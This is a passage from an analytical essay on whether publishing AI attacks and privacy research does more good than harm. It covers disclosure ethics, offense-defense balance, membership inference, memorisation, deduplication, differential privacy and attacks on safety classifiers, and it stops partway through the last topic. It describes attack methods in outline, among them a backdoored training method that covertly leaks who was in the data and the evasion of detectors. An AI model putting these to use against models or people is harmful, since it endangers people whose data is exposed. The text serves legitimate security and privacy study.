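Forecasts are much less reliable when the effects depend on politics. *A brief list of ways AI safety efforts could be net negative* quotes Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, as saying that most things that touch policy have a high chance of doing harm. He includes alignment research, because policy will depend partly on how easy the problem looks. A successful paper could persuade a government that it needn't intervene.

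People who keep the division face this difficulty too, because they favour safety research on the forecast that it will do more good than other research. But they make that forecast for a whole category at once. It will sometimes be wrong about a particular project, but it doesn't depend on the judgement of a researcher who may have other reasons to want that project to go ahead.

It seems sensible for a funder to use categories to decide which proposals to consider and forecasts to choose among them, giving most weight to effects that depend on few other people's decisions. Some forecasts will be wrong, so it also matters how easily the funder can stop funding the work. The EA Forum post recommends continuing safety research when its value is uncertain, because a research programme is easier to stop than to start. A commenter replied that a programme is often harder to stop than to start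 once people are being paid to do the work, especially if only those people know enough to judge it.

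## The arguments for and against publishing attacks

Nobody can withdraw an attack once people have read about it, so researchers have to decide beforehand whether publishing it will protect more people than it endangers. Many security researchers think it usually will, and their best evidence comes from defences that people trusted even though they didn't work.

### Why security researchers publish

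Nicholas Carlini, who has worked at Google DeepMind and Anthropic, argues in *Why I attack* (2024) that people can't fix a weakness they don't know about. He says he attacks systems mostly because he enjoys puzzles, but he also thinks the work is important. He thinks no standard test can show that a defence is secure, because the attack that matters is the one designed for that particular defence.

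Artists can use Glaze, for example, to make small changes to their images before posting them. The changes are supposed to stop image generators from learning to copy the artists' style. Hönig, Rando and colleagues (2024) tested Glaze and two similar tools on the work of 10 artists for their paper *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI*. The team included Carlini and Florian Tramèr, who leads much of the research on attacks at ETH Zurich.

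Researchers showed people pairs of AI images in an artist's style, one from a model trained on protected art and the other from a model trained on unprotected art. If the protection did nothing, people would prefer each about half the time. When the researchers used their best method for removing the protection, people typically chose the image from the model trained on protected art more than 40% of the time. For Glaze, the figure was 30% even when the researchers didn't try to remove the protection, whereas the Glaze team's own evaluation implied 10% at most.

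An artist who trusted these tools might have posted work she would otherwise have kept offline. The techniques for removing the protection predate the tools, so forgers could have used them from the start. Publishing gave artists information they could act on without teaching competent forgers much, so the case for it is strong here.

The team behind Glaze thanked the researchers for the rigorous test and early notice, and released an update. But it rejected the idea that imperfect protection is worse than none, comparing Glaze to spam filters and antivirus software. That's a fair answer for an artist who has to post her work anyway, but less reassuring for one who posts only because she believes the tool works. A year later, another team found significant weaknesses in Glaze and a related tool, according to the University of Cambridge's *AI art protection tools still leave creators at risk,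 researchers say* (2025).

Poor testing is a wider problem. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) write in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* that a decade of work on defending machine-learning models has made slow progress even on simple problems, often because researchers didn't test their defences rigorously. They think the situation is worse for large language models.

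Demonstrations can also get companies to act. Carlini told OpenAI about a way to copy part of one of its models, and OpenAI changed its system before he published. Someone else independently discovered the same attack and published it a week after he did. This only partly supports the claim that hostile parties may already know an attack, because someone who publishes such a discovery probably has more expertise than most criminals.

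The effect on lawmakers is harder to show. Lermen and colleagues hope their deanonymisation study will lead policymakers to consider suitable regulations. But lawmakers can also overreact. Domingo-Ferrer (2025), in *How Worrying Are Privacy Attacks Against Machine Learning?*, argues that EU rules treat releasing a model as about as risky as releasing the personal data it was trained on, which he considers overcautious. He suspects rushed drafting was the cause, but frightening demonstrations could have the same effect.

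### Why publication may help attackers more

Critics can accept all of this and still doubt that defenders benefit most from a paper. A stalker only needs a method that works on one person, but a forum has to change what thousands of people can download to protect its users, and the users have to change how they write. The paper may save the stalker weeks of work and leave the forum with a problem it can't solve.

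Some harms also have no remedy. A woman who has posted about her divorce under a pseudonym for ten years can delete her account, but not the copies that other people have made. Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that there is typically no defence once such data is available. In a blog post about the study, they also concede that publishing could speed up misuse, and add that safeguards at AI companies don't prevent misuse of open models, which people can run without monitoring.

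Another objection is that building a good attack can mean building a better system. In 2019 a team at the University of Washington built Grover, a language model for writing fake news, so that researchers could study the threat and learn to detect it. The team published the code and, some months later, the model, which gave others a working fake-news generator. The objection applies less to the Glaze study, which combined existing tools. How far it applies to the deanonymisation study depends on how much the researchers' design adds to what an ordinary chatbot can already do.

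It's hard to settle the dispute by looking at past harm. According to Vaudano's lecture notes on *The security of LLMs*, Carlini told students at Berkeley that there had been several thousand papers on attacking machine learning but "basically no attacks". The papers evidently hadn't helped many criminals, but they can't have prevented many crimes either. Carlini also said that this had changed and that the danger was already present, so the years with few attacks may be a poor guide.

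### When knowledge favours the defender

*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) gives the most systematic account of when publication prevents more misuse than it enables. Shevlane and Dafoe wrote it after OpenAI delayed the full release of GPT-2 in 2019 over concerns about misuse. Many people in that debate borrowed their arguments from software security, and Shevlane and Dafoe wanted to know whether those arguments also applied to AI. They consider only deliberate misuse and leave out the other benefits of open science.

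How much publication helps attackers depends partly on whether they would get the knowledge anyway, by discovering it themselves or hearing it from one another. It also depends on whether they read and understand research, what else they need to carry out the attack, and how easily they can use knowledge meant for defence to improve it. For example, someone who knows how a detector works may find it easier to avoid.

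The people who gain most from a publication are in what Shevlane and Dafoe call a "Goldilocks zone". They are capable enough to apply the method but not to discover it. An intelligence agency may be above the zone, and a person who can't follow the paper may be below it.

Defenders might also have had the knowledge anyway, and they need the ability to use it. Shevlane and Dafoe list three other factors that determine how much good a warning does. The first is how many more people start working on a solution because of it. The second is whether an effective solution exists, which is less likely if the weakness is fundamental to the system, the attack is hard to detect or the attack would overwhelm any defence. The third is how easily the solution spreads. A website's owner can fix its code centrally, but replacing the locks in every apartment building takes years.

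The table applies these factors to an ordinary software flaw and to the deanonymisation of people from their posts.

| Factor | Ordinary software flaw | Deanonymisation from posts |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers would have it anyway | Often, because such flaws are fairly easy to find | Skilled attackers probably, a casual stalker perhaps not |
| Attackers can use the publication | Very easily if it includes working code | With some effort, since the researchers withheld their code |
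| Defenders would know anyway | Often not, because there are many hidden flaws | AI companies probably, most forum users not |
| More people work on a solution | The vendor's programmers, who know what to fix | Researchers and platforms, if they see it as their problem |
| An effective solution exists | Usually, often within weeks | Only partly, and hardly at all for old posts |
| The solution spreads easily | Yes, through automatic updates | No, because each platform and user has to act |

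Shevlane and Dafoe expect AI research to favour defenders less than software security does, mainly because AI can exploit ordinary social habits. They mention criminals who used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone. The attack relied on people recognising each other by voice, a habit too useful to give up. Deanonymisation is similarly hard to prevent, because the details that identify people are often what make their posts worth reading.

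Shevlane and Dafoe also doubt that automatic detection would solve the problem. Attackers can train a system to evade a detector, and detecting fake voices might require monitoring everyone's calls. The defenders are often large technology companies that would have discovered the method themselves. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publication would make misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases.

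That conclusion is cautious enough to be plausible, but part of the argument is dated. In 2020 they thought that few people outside AI research could come up with a paper's insights themselves. Attackers can now ask a capable model for help, which makes independent discovery easier, so publishing a paper may help them less. But a model can also help people use a paper they could never have followed on their own. It isn't clear which effect is larger.

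### Flaws that nobody can fix

Shevlane and Dafoe think there is much less reason to publish an attack that has no remedy, while Carlini thinks the lack of a remedy makes early publication more urgent. If someone breaks an encryption method, for example, nobody can protect the encrypted files that are already public, and the longer the attack stays secret, the more people come to rely on the method.

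Both can be right, because a warning may help people avoid future harm even when it can't undo past exposure. An artist can stop relying on a broken tool, and someone opening a new account can leave out her employer and home town. But publication may put the woman with ten years of old posts in more danger, because she can't take them back now. Carlini's claim that most of the damage has already happened is true only if attackers already have the method or soon will.

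His own practice shows why it matters whether users can avoid the harm. As a student at Berkeley, he found a flaw that would have let him change other students' enrolment and even withdraw them from the university. Everyone who had built the system had left. He kept quiet for four years, because students couldn't stop using the system and publishing would only have told attackers how to exploit it.

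A leaked database is much easier to contain than a general method of inference. If a clinic leaves its patient records open on the web, a researcher can tell the clinic, which can close the database the same afternoon. Anyone who copied the records still has them, but no one else can get them. The researcher can then publish the lesson without exposing more patients. A method for inferring who wrote a set of posts has no owner who could shut it down. It would work on archives that don't exist yet, and closing one forum doesn't protect people who wrote on another.

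### Estimating the effect of publication

The dispute becomes clearer with a simple calculation:

Net benefit = harm prevented by defenders who act − harm from attackers who would not otherwise have had the method

Suppose attackers who already have a method would unmask 1,000 people over the next two years. A paper leads platforms and users to take precautions that stop 30% of attempts, which protects 300 people. The paper also gives the method to 20 new attackers, who each target 10 people. The same precautions stop 30% of those 200 attempts, so the new attackers unmask 140 people. Publishing therefore reduces the number of people unmasked by 160. In the table, each row after the first changes one of these invented figures.

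| Assumption | Harm prevented | Harm added | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting figures | 300 | 140 | +160 |
| 40 new attackers instead of 20 | 300 | 280 | +20 |
| Precautions stop 10% of attempts instead of 30% | 100 | 180 | −80 |
| Existing attackers would unmask 100 people instead of 1,000 | 30 | 140 | −110 |
| New attackers do three times as much harm to each victim | 300 | 420 | −120 |

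Publishing would still do more good than harm if the number of new attackers doubled, but not if it reached 43. How defenders respond matters more. If their precautions stop less than about 17% of attempts, publishing does more harm than good. A researcher who knows that no platform intends to act should therefore be much less willing to publish, however alarming the results are.

The number of existing attacks matters too. If few people are being unmasked, a warning can prevent little harm, and much of the defenders' work after publication goes into protecting people from attackers the paper has helped. So the case for publishing requires that attackers are already unmasking people or are likely to start soon, not just that they could.

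Lermen and colleagues partly address this. They expect that almost anyone will be able to carry out the attack as models improve, and want people to prepare while it still takes some skill. If they're right, the paper adds harm only until new attackers would have had the method anyway. The benefit is also temporary, because defenders would eventually have noticed the attacks without the paper.

The calculation can also go wrong if researchers overstate how well an attack works. Domingo-Ferrer argues that membership inference is rarely conclusive. Suppose Alice finds a record in a model's training data that matches her neighbour Neil's age, job and postcode. Unless the data covers the whole population, the record might belong to someone similar. If several records match but show different incomes, she still doesn't know what Neil earns. These limits reduce the harm from old and new attackers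 alike, so they needn't change whether publishing is beneficial. But if both figures are a tenth as large, the net benefit falls from 160 people to 16, and the drawbacks of the precautions may outweigh it. For example, Domingo-Ferrer notes that differential privacy can reduce a model's accuracy by ten percentage points or more.

It also matters whether we are judging one paper or a whole field. Shevlane and Dafoe think researchers should ignore the argument that someone else has published or soon will, and should choose the policy they would want the whole field to follow. This seems right for conferences and funders, since attackers could learn a great deal from a hundred papers that each add little to the last. But one researcher can't control the other ninety-nine papers, so when she decides whether to publish, I would still consider how much her own paper adds.

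### Publishing with less risk

Before publishing an attack, researchers can privately warn the people who could fix the flaw. Carlini gave OpenAI 90 days to fix a flaw that let him extract training data from ChatGPT. He publishes most other attacks of this kind immediately, because nobody can fix a model that people have already downloaded, and someone who doesn't know about the attack might train another model on sensitive data. Researchers could give the largest platforms and AI companies a few months' notice of a deanonymisation attack, but they couldn't privately warn every pseudonymous user.

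Researchers can also describe an attack without releasing the code. Shevlane and Dafoe expect this to hinder less capable attackers most, since experts can rebuild the code from a paper. In 2019 two master's students replicated GPT-2 to show that withholding it was futile. They showed that withholding it wouldn't stop two capable students, but many would-be attackers are less capable.

The Glaze dispute gives some evidence of how much code matters. The Glaze team first tested its own version of the attack, then found that the researchers' original code produced better images. Even these experts had not matched the original from a written description. Withholding code can therefore slow attackers down, but it can also lead defenders to underestimate an attack. Sharing the code privately with the defenders, as the researchers did here, avoids much of that problem.

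Researchers can also avoid exposing real secrets in their experiments. Lermen and colleagues mostly used accounts whose owners had publicly linked them to their names, and removed the identifying details before testing the attack. They also split each person's history in two and tried to match the halves. People who link their accounts probably reveal more about themselves than people who are hiding their identity, so the results may overstate how often the attack would succeed on real targets.

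The exception was Lermen and colleagues' experiment on the redacted interviews that Tianshi Li had already attacked. They withheld the names and pointed to the earlier attack. That limits the additional harm, but an earlier attack on someone isn't permission for another. Asking for consent can also be difficult. Hönig and colleagues wanted artists to judge their results, but most of those they approached were reluctant to join a study that would show the limits of protective tools. The researchers used paid online workers instead.

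Researchers can also restrict who gets access to a tool. For a time, researchers could obtain the larger version of Grover only by emailing the team. Limiting access lets defenders examine a tool before everyone has it, provided someone can tell defenders from attackers. Shevlane and Dafoe also suggest that researchers put extra work into defensive tools and release those more widely than the attack.

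### What conferences require

Security conferences have begun to make researchers explain their choices about publishing attacks. *A Guide to Stakeholder Analysis for Cybersecurity Researchers* (2025) notes that publishing security research can cause harm by giving malicious people tools and methods. USENIX, an association that runs one of the main security conferences, required authors in its 2025 guidelines to consider ethics thoroughly, but didn't require them to follow the guidelines precisely.

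The 2026 rules were more specific. USENIX required an ethics appendix of up to one page and a statement that the team's plans after publication were ethical. The chairs could reject a paper without full review if the appendix was missing or inadequate. Every author had to confirm compliance individually. In the final version, USENIX wanted an analysis of how the research affected each group with a stake in it, or a justification for using another approach.

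The same conference also required authors to share their code and data or give a satisfactory reason for withholding them. USENIX listed ethical concerns about interview transcripts and zero-day exploits (attacks on flaws that have no fix yet) among the possible reasons. Even then, it expected authors to share whatever else they could. This seems a sensible compromise, because researchers can keep dangerous code private but have to defend the decision to people who understand it.

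In its preliminary call for 2027, USENIX "strongly encouraged" authors to include an ethics section. Reviewers are to assess the ethics of both the research and its implications, and may reject a paper on those grounds. Most papers should need only a short analysis, but those that involve new or substantial risks should receive more effort.

At NeurIPS, the machine-learning conference, the checklist item on broader impact is less demanding because authors can satisfy it without defending a disclosure plan. Many privacy attacks involve machine learning, so a team may be able to choose between the two kinds of venue. It can also post a paper online before any conference reviews it. Ethics rules are therefore more likely to change how researchers plan a study than to keep a dangerous method secret.

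## Whether privacy defences make models better or worse

Ethics rules won't keep every attack secret, so the people whose records are in a model's training data depend on defences. A defence can also make the model more or less capable. If defences usually make models more capable, a strict rule against capability gains would exclude much of the most useful privacy research.

### When a more accurate model is also more private

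A model's loss measures how wrong its answers are, and it is usually lower on the model's training records than on new ones. A model with a large gap overfits, which means it has learned details of its training records that don't help with other cases. Membership inference uses this gap to guess whether a particular record was in the training data.

*Privacy Risk in Machine Learning* (Yeom, Giacomelli and colleagues, 2017) calculates how much the gap helps an attacker. In its test, a coin toss decides whether the attacker gets a record from the training data or a fresh one from the same population. The attacker's advantage is the share of training records correctly identified minus the share of fresh records mistaken for training records. Guessing gives an advantage of 0, and a perfect attack gives practically 1.

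They analysed a very simple attack on a model whose loss can never exceed some bound. The attacker divides the loss on the record by the bound and answers "not in the training data" with that probability. The result is:

Advantage = (test loss − training loss) / bound

Test loss here means the average loss on new records. Suppose it is 0.4, the training loss is 0.1 and the bound is 1. The attacker then identifies 90% of the training records but also mistakes 60% of the new records for training records, so his advantage is 0.3. He is right 65% of the time, compared with 50% if he guessed. The table shows how different changes to the model would affect him.

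| Change to the model | Training loss | Test loss | Advantage | Performance on new records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.3 | Unchanged |
| Learns general patterns better | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | Better |
| Fits its training records less closely | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.1 | Unchanged |
| Improves equally on old and new records | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.3 | Better |
| Becomes bad at everything | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.0 | Worse |

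A developer who lowers the test loss without changing the training loss improves both privacy and accuracy. But the gap between the two losses can also close without any gain in accuracy, and vice versa.

Yeom and colleagues also proved that a small gap doesn't guarantee privacy. They designed a training method that secretly adds artificial records derived from the real ones. Someone who knows the key can then use special queries to identify almost perfectly who was in the training data, while the model behaves much as before on ordinary queries. The method worked in image-recognition networks with very little loss of accuracy. A hospital is unlikely to sabotage its own model, but it might buy training software from a malicious supplier.

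### Attacks on single records

The gap is an average, so it can hide serious harm to a few people. Suppose an attack on a model trained with 10,000 patients' records identifies 100 of those patients with certainty and flags no one else. The attack's advantage is only 0.01, but 100 people have lost their privacy.

For this reason, *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) proposes judging an attack by how many training records it finds while wrongly flagging very few others, for instance at most one in 1,000. Most earlier attacks did badly on this measure, and the paper's own likelihood ratio attack was ten times as powerful.

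The attack estimates what the model's loss on a record would be if the record had been in the training data and what it would be otherwise, then checks which estimate fits the actual loss better. It needs both estimates because some records are easier to predict than others. Any medical model will have a low loss on a note about a cough, but perhaps only a model trained on a particular note about a rare metabolic disease will have a low loss on that note. *Membership Inference Attacks on Sequence Models* (2025) reports that setting a separate threshold for each record greatly improves attacks. With a single threshold, the attacker confuses easy records from outside the training data with hard ones from inside it.

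### Why an accurate model may have to memorise

Making a model more accurate may not protect people with unusual records, and may even require the model to memorise those records. *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2019) gives a theoretical reason. Photographs of birds, for example, fall into many groups by species, angle and lighting. A few groups are common and many are rare, so a training set will contain only one example of some groups. If the model can't infer that example's label from the rest of the data, it has to memorise the label to do well on new photographs from the same group.

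Some of these single examples belong to groups that will come up again, while others are oddities the model will never need. One example isn't enough to tell which is which, so the most accurate approach is to memorise both. Mislabelled records cause the same difficulty. *SoK* (2023), a review of memorisation research, notes that they look just like useful rare records during training.

Feldman defines how far a model memorises a record's label as follows:

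Memorisation = P(correct label when the record is in the training data) − P(correct label when it is not)

If a model correctly predicts a patient's diagnosis 95% of the time with her record in the training data and 10% of the time without it, the difference is 0.85. Feldman would say the model has memorised her diagnosis if this difference is above a fixed threshold, such as 0.5.

He also calculates how much accuracy a model loses by not memorising. Suppose there are 50,000 possible groups and 50,000 training examples, and the second most common group is half as common as the first, the third is a third as common as the first, and so on. About 17% of the examples are then the only ones from their group. With ten equally common labels, the best possible method makes errors on about 15% of new cases, compared with about 22% for a method that doesn't fit those single examples.

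This result is about labels, so it doesn't imply that a language model must be able to recite anyone's medical notes. It also depends on how common rare groups are and how well a model can infer their labels from other data. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), a survey, says it is unclear how far this kind of theory applies to more typical datasets. But *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) suggests that memorising rare examples can also help a model handle new combinations of their features.

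If Feldman is right, a model that memorises the diagnosis of a patient with a rare disease helps the next patient with the same disease, but makes the first patient's record easier to detect. Limiting memorisation protects her, but gives people like her worse diagnoses. More patients with the disease in the training data would ease this conflict, because the model could then learn what they have in common.

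### Removing repeated text

A model usually gains little from seeing the same text, such as an advertisement, thousands of times. *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (Lee, Ippolito and colleagues, 2021) found that C4, a standard collection of web pages, contained one 61-word sentence more than 60,000 times.

"Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better" describes two ways to remove duplicates. One finds identical passages of at least 50 tokens (words or word fragments). It sorts every possible starting point by the text that follows, which puts identical passages next to each other, and then deletes the extra copies. The other finds whole documents that are nearly the same, such as flight advertisements that differ only in the city and date.

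Lee and colleagues trained models with 1.5 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) on the original and cleaned versions of C4. They then had each model write 100,000 passages without a prompt and measured how much of the output consisted of passages copied from the training data.

| Training data | Copied after one pass through the data | Copied after two passes |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.926% | 1.571% |
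| Near-duplicate documents removed | 0.189% | 0.264% |
| Identical passages removed | 0.138% | 0.168% |

Training on the cleaned data didn't make the models worse overall. Lee and colleagues measured this by perplexity, a model's uncertainty about the next token, where lower is better. Removing identical passages lowered perplexity on Wikipedia articles by almost 3 points. The cleaned datasets were also up to 19% smaller, which made training cheaper.

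In *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models*, Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel (2022) studied how much removing duplicate passages from training data helps against attackers. They found that a model produced a passage that occurred ten times in its training data about 1,000 times as often as one that occurred once. They also generated a million samples from each of two models that Lee and colleagues had trained. The model trained on the original data reproduced 1,427,212 different passages from it, while the model trained with exact duplicates removed reproduced 68,090.

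Attackers also need to recognise which passages a model has copied. The best method Kandpal and colleagues tested was the usual one of comparing the model with a second model. Removing duplicates from the training data made the model recite much less, but attackers could still often tell when it did, because the method's AUROC (where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect) fell only from 0.88 to 0.87.

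Removing duplicates therefore helps someone whose phone number is on 500 web pages more than a patient whose record appears once, because a model was already unlikely to reproduce that record word for word. Lee and colleagues warn that this defence isn't enough to protect passwords or medical records. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022) also points out that no practical method finds every duplicate in hundreds of gigabytes of text.

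Removing duplicates does not always improve quality. In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023), small models trained on 100 million unique tokens had a higher test loss when the researchers had removed duplicates. However, the test text came from the original collection, so it may have favoured models that had seen the duplicates. Lee and colleagues add that some tasks, such as answering factual questions without looking anything up, require memorisation. Deleting a repeated passage could also remove its author's name.

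Deduplication is the clearest case of a defence that improves both privacy and capability. It also shows how little we can learn from a label, since Lee and colleagues emphasised better models and left privacy mostly for future work, whereas Kandpal and colleagues presented the same technique as a privacy defence. Kandpal and colleagues probably did little to speed up capabilities, because developers were already using deduplication. They mainly gave developers a better reason to deduplicate thoroughly. *GPT-NeoX-20B* (2022) reports that all but two of the larger language models publicly known at the time either used some form of deduplication or came with too little information to tell.

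### How differential privacy works

Differential privacy does protect records that appear only once. It requires that, for any possible outcome of training:

P(outcome with the record) ≤ e^ε × P(outcome without the record) + δ

Epsilon (ε) limits how much adding or removing one record can change the probability of an outcome, and delta (δ) allows a very small exception. A smaller epsilon means stronger privacy. If delta is 0, adding or removing a record can make an outcome at most about 1.1 times as likely when epsilon is 0.1, and about 7.4 times as likely when epsilon is 2.

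Yeom and colleagues proved that, when delta is 0, an attacker's advantage can't exceed e^ε − 1, which is about 0.11 for an epsilon of 0.1. For an epsilon of 2 the limit is 6.4, which is uninformative because no advantage can exceed 1. A tighter calculation gives a limit of 0.76, so the guarantee alone still allows a fairly successful attack, though actual attacks may be much less successful.

To train a model this way, the developer calculates a gradient for each example, which gives the direction and size of the change that would reduce the model's loss on that example. The developer then clips any gradient longer than a set limit, shortening it to that limit. With a limit of 1, gradients of length 0.5, 2 and 10 become 0.5, 1 and 1. The developer adds the gradients together, adds random noise in proportion to the limit, and uses the result to update the model. Clipping limits the influence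 of any one example, and the noise hides most of what remains.

Both steps tend to make the model less accurate. Unusual examples often have large gradients, so clipping can remove much of what the model would have learned from them, and noise can obscure a pattern that only a few examples share. The loss of accuracy varies with the task. In results that Feldman cites, private training reduced accuracy from 99.2% to 98% on handwritten digits, and from 92.8% to 82.7% on photographs of house numbers.

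### A language model trained privately from the start

Google released VaultGemma, a private language model with 1 billion parameters, in September 2025. The guarantee has an epsilon of at most 2 and a delta of about one in nine billion. To keep the noise small compared with what the model was learning, the developers used about 518,000 sequences of 1,024 tokens in each update. Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues (2025), in *VaultGemma*, the technical report, compare it with a non-private Google model of the same size and with the largest GPT-2, which has 1.5 billion parameters. These are some of the scores:

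| Test | VaultGemma | Gemma 3 (not private) | GPT-2 (not private) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-E (easy science questions) | 51.78 | 71.34 | 51.10 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a sensible continuation) | 39.09 | 61.04 | 47.91 |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 11.24 | 39.75 | 6.00 |

In Google's announcement, Sinha and McKenna (2025) write that private training now produces models about as useful as non-private ones from roughly five years ago. This somewhat overstates private training's performance on HellaSwag, where GPT-2, from 2019, does clearly better than VaultGemma. But privacy doesn't explain the whole gap between VaultGemma and Gemma 3, because VaultGemma also used an older design.

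Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues gave VaultGemma 50 tokens from each of about a million training samples and checked whether it reproduced the next 50. They found no memorisation, even when they counted near matches. All the non-private Gemma models had memorised some text, although newer ones had memorised less.

The guarantee covers individual sequences rather than people, and it treats each copy of a document separately. A document could occur up to seven times in the training data. Extending the guarantee to all seven copies in the simplest way raises epsilon from 2 to 14, which would let the document make an outcome more than a million times as likely. Kandpal and colleagues therefore think developers should remove duplicates even when they use differential privacy.

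### When private training makes a model less safe

A less capable model can also be less safe. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues, 2026) found that private training makes models state more falsehoods. The researchers trained GPT-J, an older model with 6 billion parameters, on about 20,000 Wikipedia articles, including some about recent AI products the model couldn't have known about. They then had it write articles about those products and checked its claims against the originals.

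After GPT-J received extra training without differential privacy, the originals supported 37.7% of its claims on average. The figure was 33.8% with an epsilon of 16 and 31.6% with an epsilon of 8, which is no better than the 32.9% from before the extra training. Human raters also found more unsupported claims in the private model's output. On science topics, VaultGemma scored 39.5% and Gemma 3 scored 50.4%. GPT-2 did about as well as VaultGemma, although it came out before the articles were written.

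Ramesh and colleagues think this happens partly because noise spreads a model's predictions over more possible words, including wrong ones. When the model has failed to learn a fact, it often makes something up rather than just leaving the fact out. For a hospital that wants help with discharge summaries, these errors could be more dangerous than a small risk of leaking a record.

In another experiment, they trained GPT-2 on invented facts, such as the capitals of fictional places. Without a privacy defence, the model could learn a fact that appeared once in each of 15 passes through the data. With an epsilon of 30, a fact had to appear 60 times in each pass, and with an epsilon of 13 or less the model learned none of the facts. The experiment probably exaggerates the problem for large models, because it used only 30 facts, which left little data to average out the noise. VaultGemma has a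 much stricter epsilon and still answers some trivia questions.

Noise might also interfere with teaching a model to behave well. *Vision Paper* (2026) considers a method that trains a model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Early in training, the model hardly distinguishes between the two, so noise could mask the small difference it needs to learn from. This is a conjecture, but it would be a serious problem if it made private models worse at learning to refuse to help stalkers.

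Private training doesn't always make a model worse. *LLM-CEG* (2026) reports that a non-private model had almost completely memorised its training data. An attacker had an advantage of 0.358 against it, and its perplexity on general text was about 180. With differential privacy, the attacker's advantage fell to 0.10 or less and perplexity improved to around 120. This fits the formula from Yeom and colleagues, because noise can stop a model from overfitting. But the non-private model overfitted so badly that a simpler remedy, such as stopping training earlier, might also have helped.

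Research that reduces the performance lost to differential privacy makes private models more capable. So far, these gains have mostly brought private models closer to what non-private models can already do, so they seem unlikely to speed up progress in the most advanced AI unless privacy also gives developers data they couldn't otherwise use.

### Removing sensitive details from text

Text sanitisation means removing or replacing sensitive details in text before a model processes it. Developers can sanitise training data, and users can sanitise a question before sending it to a chatbot.

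Suppose a doctor asks a chatbot about Maria, a 34-year-old harbour pilot who is ten weeks pregnant and takes a drug that might harm the baby. If the doctor asks whether Maria should keep taking the drug, her pregnancy is essential and her job probably isn't. Her job becomes essential if the doctor asks whether the drug's side effects make it unsafe for her to work. Neither question requires her name. *Demystifying the Privacy-Utility Trade-off in LLM Interactions* (2026) similarly finds that the usefulness of sensitive information depends heavily on context, so a fixed list of details to delete will remove too much for some questions and too little for others.

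Removing Maria's name may not be enough to hide her identity. If 4,000 women of her age live in the region and one in 2,000 of them is a harbour pilot, about two fit the description. Replacing "harbour pilot" with "works in transport" might leave 200. For the question about work, the doctor could write "has a job that requires constant alertness", which keeps the detail relevant to the answer while revealing less about her.

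Choosing a good replacement requires understanding the question, so sanitisation should improve as models become more capable. But a more capable model is also better at working out Maria's job from the details that remain. Sanitisation doesn't provide the kind of guarantee that differential privacy does, and Ramesh and colleagues consider simple anonymisation insufficient. Sanitisation also doesn't usually make the chatbot more capable, since at best the answer is as good as it would have been with every detail included.

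### Privacy technology as a route to more data

A privacy defence could increase capabilities much more by persuading people to share data they now keep to themselves. In *Unlocking a Million Times More Data for AI*, an essay for the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, Trask and Strahm write that a large increase in available data has accompanied every major leap in AI. They estimate that leading models train on a few hundred terabytes, while the world has digitised 180–200 zettabytes. They conclude that data isn't scarce, but AI developers lack access to it.

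OpenMined's *Introduction to Attribution-Based Control (ABC)* proposes a way for people to contribute data to AI while keeping control over how developers use it. In ordinary training, developers copy the data and the model blends it together, so nobody can easily withdraw a contribution or trace its effect. According to the paper, attribution-based control could reduce risks to privacy, among many others, and also unlock at least a million times more data and computing power. If that is right, the same technology would both protect privacy and greatly increase capabilities.

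The data estimate seems plausible as a count of bytes. If a leading model trains on 300 terabytes, 180 zettabytes is about 600 million times as much, so the claim of a million times as much holds even if only one byte in 600 is useful. But bytes are a poor measure of what a model can learn. Much stored data is video, backups and copies, and the work on duplicates shows that removing repeated text can leave a model no worse. A smaller collection of medical records or engineering data might matter more than its size suggests. Owners may also withhold data for reasons other than privacy, such as keeping an advantage over competitors.

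Differential privacy could also let developers train on data they otherwise couldn't use, although, judging by VaultGemma's scores, the data would have to be valuable to make up for the lost accuracy. Sinha and McKenna found that relaxing the privacy guarantee brings diminishing returns unless developers also use more data or computing power. Developers who train with differential privacy therefore have a strong reason to collect more data.

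Using more data also puts more people at risk. A defence that makes each record ten times less likely to leak reduces the expected number of leaks only if developers use fewer than ten times as many records. The effect on privacy also depends on what developers would have done without the defence, as with the tool that searches a model for memorised data.

The finished model can threaten privacy too. *You Still See Me* (2024) warns that privacy techniques may keep people "un-seen" while developers build a surveillance system that will watch them. Differential privacy can't prevent this, because it only limits what a system learns from any one person's photograph, and the system can still learn to recognise faces from everyone else's.

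## What privacy attacks add to capabilities, and who gains

Research on a privacy attack can advance capabilities by improving the best models, or it can spread an ability to people who lacked it. Improving the best models affects AI development as a whole, while spreading an ability mainly affects the people whom its new users target. Many attack papers do neither, because they only measure how much a model leaks.

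### Measuring what a safety tool leaks

Companies run safety classifiers alongside their chatbots to flag dangerous requests and, increasingly, users in distress. A classifier has to learn from examples of distress, so it may depend on some of the most private conversations a company holds. Hughes, Jha and colleagues tested whether an outsider could tell which conversations a classifier had learned from (*Boundary-targeted Membership Inference Attacks on Safety Classifiers*, 2026).

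They built their own classifiers from four language models with 1 to 12 billion parameters, using public datasets that included emotional-support conversations and therapy transcripts. The attack uses the usual comparison with a second model, here a reference classifier that learned from different conversations. The attacker submits a conversation to both and notes how confident each is in the correct label:

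Score = log(target's confidence) − log(reference's confidence)

Suppose the target model assigns a 90% probability that a conversation shows distress, and the reference model assigns 50%. The score is the natural logarithm of the ratio of these probabilities, which is 0.59. For an easier conversation, where the probabilities are 99% and 98%, the score is 0.01. A high score suggests that the target model has memorised the conversation.

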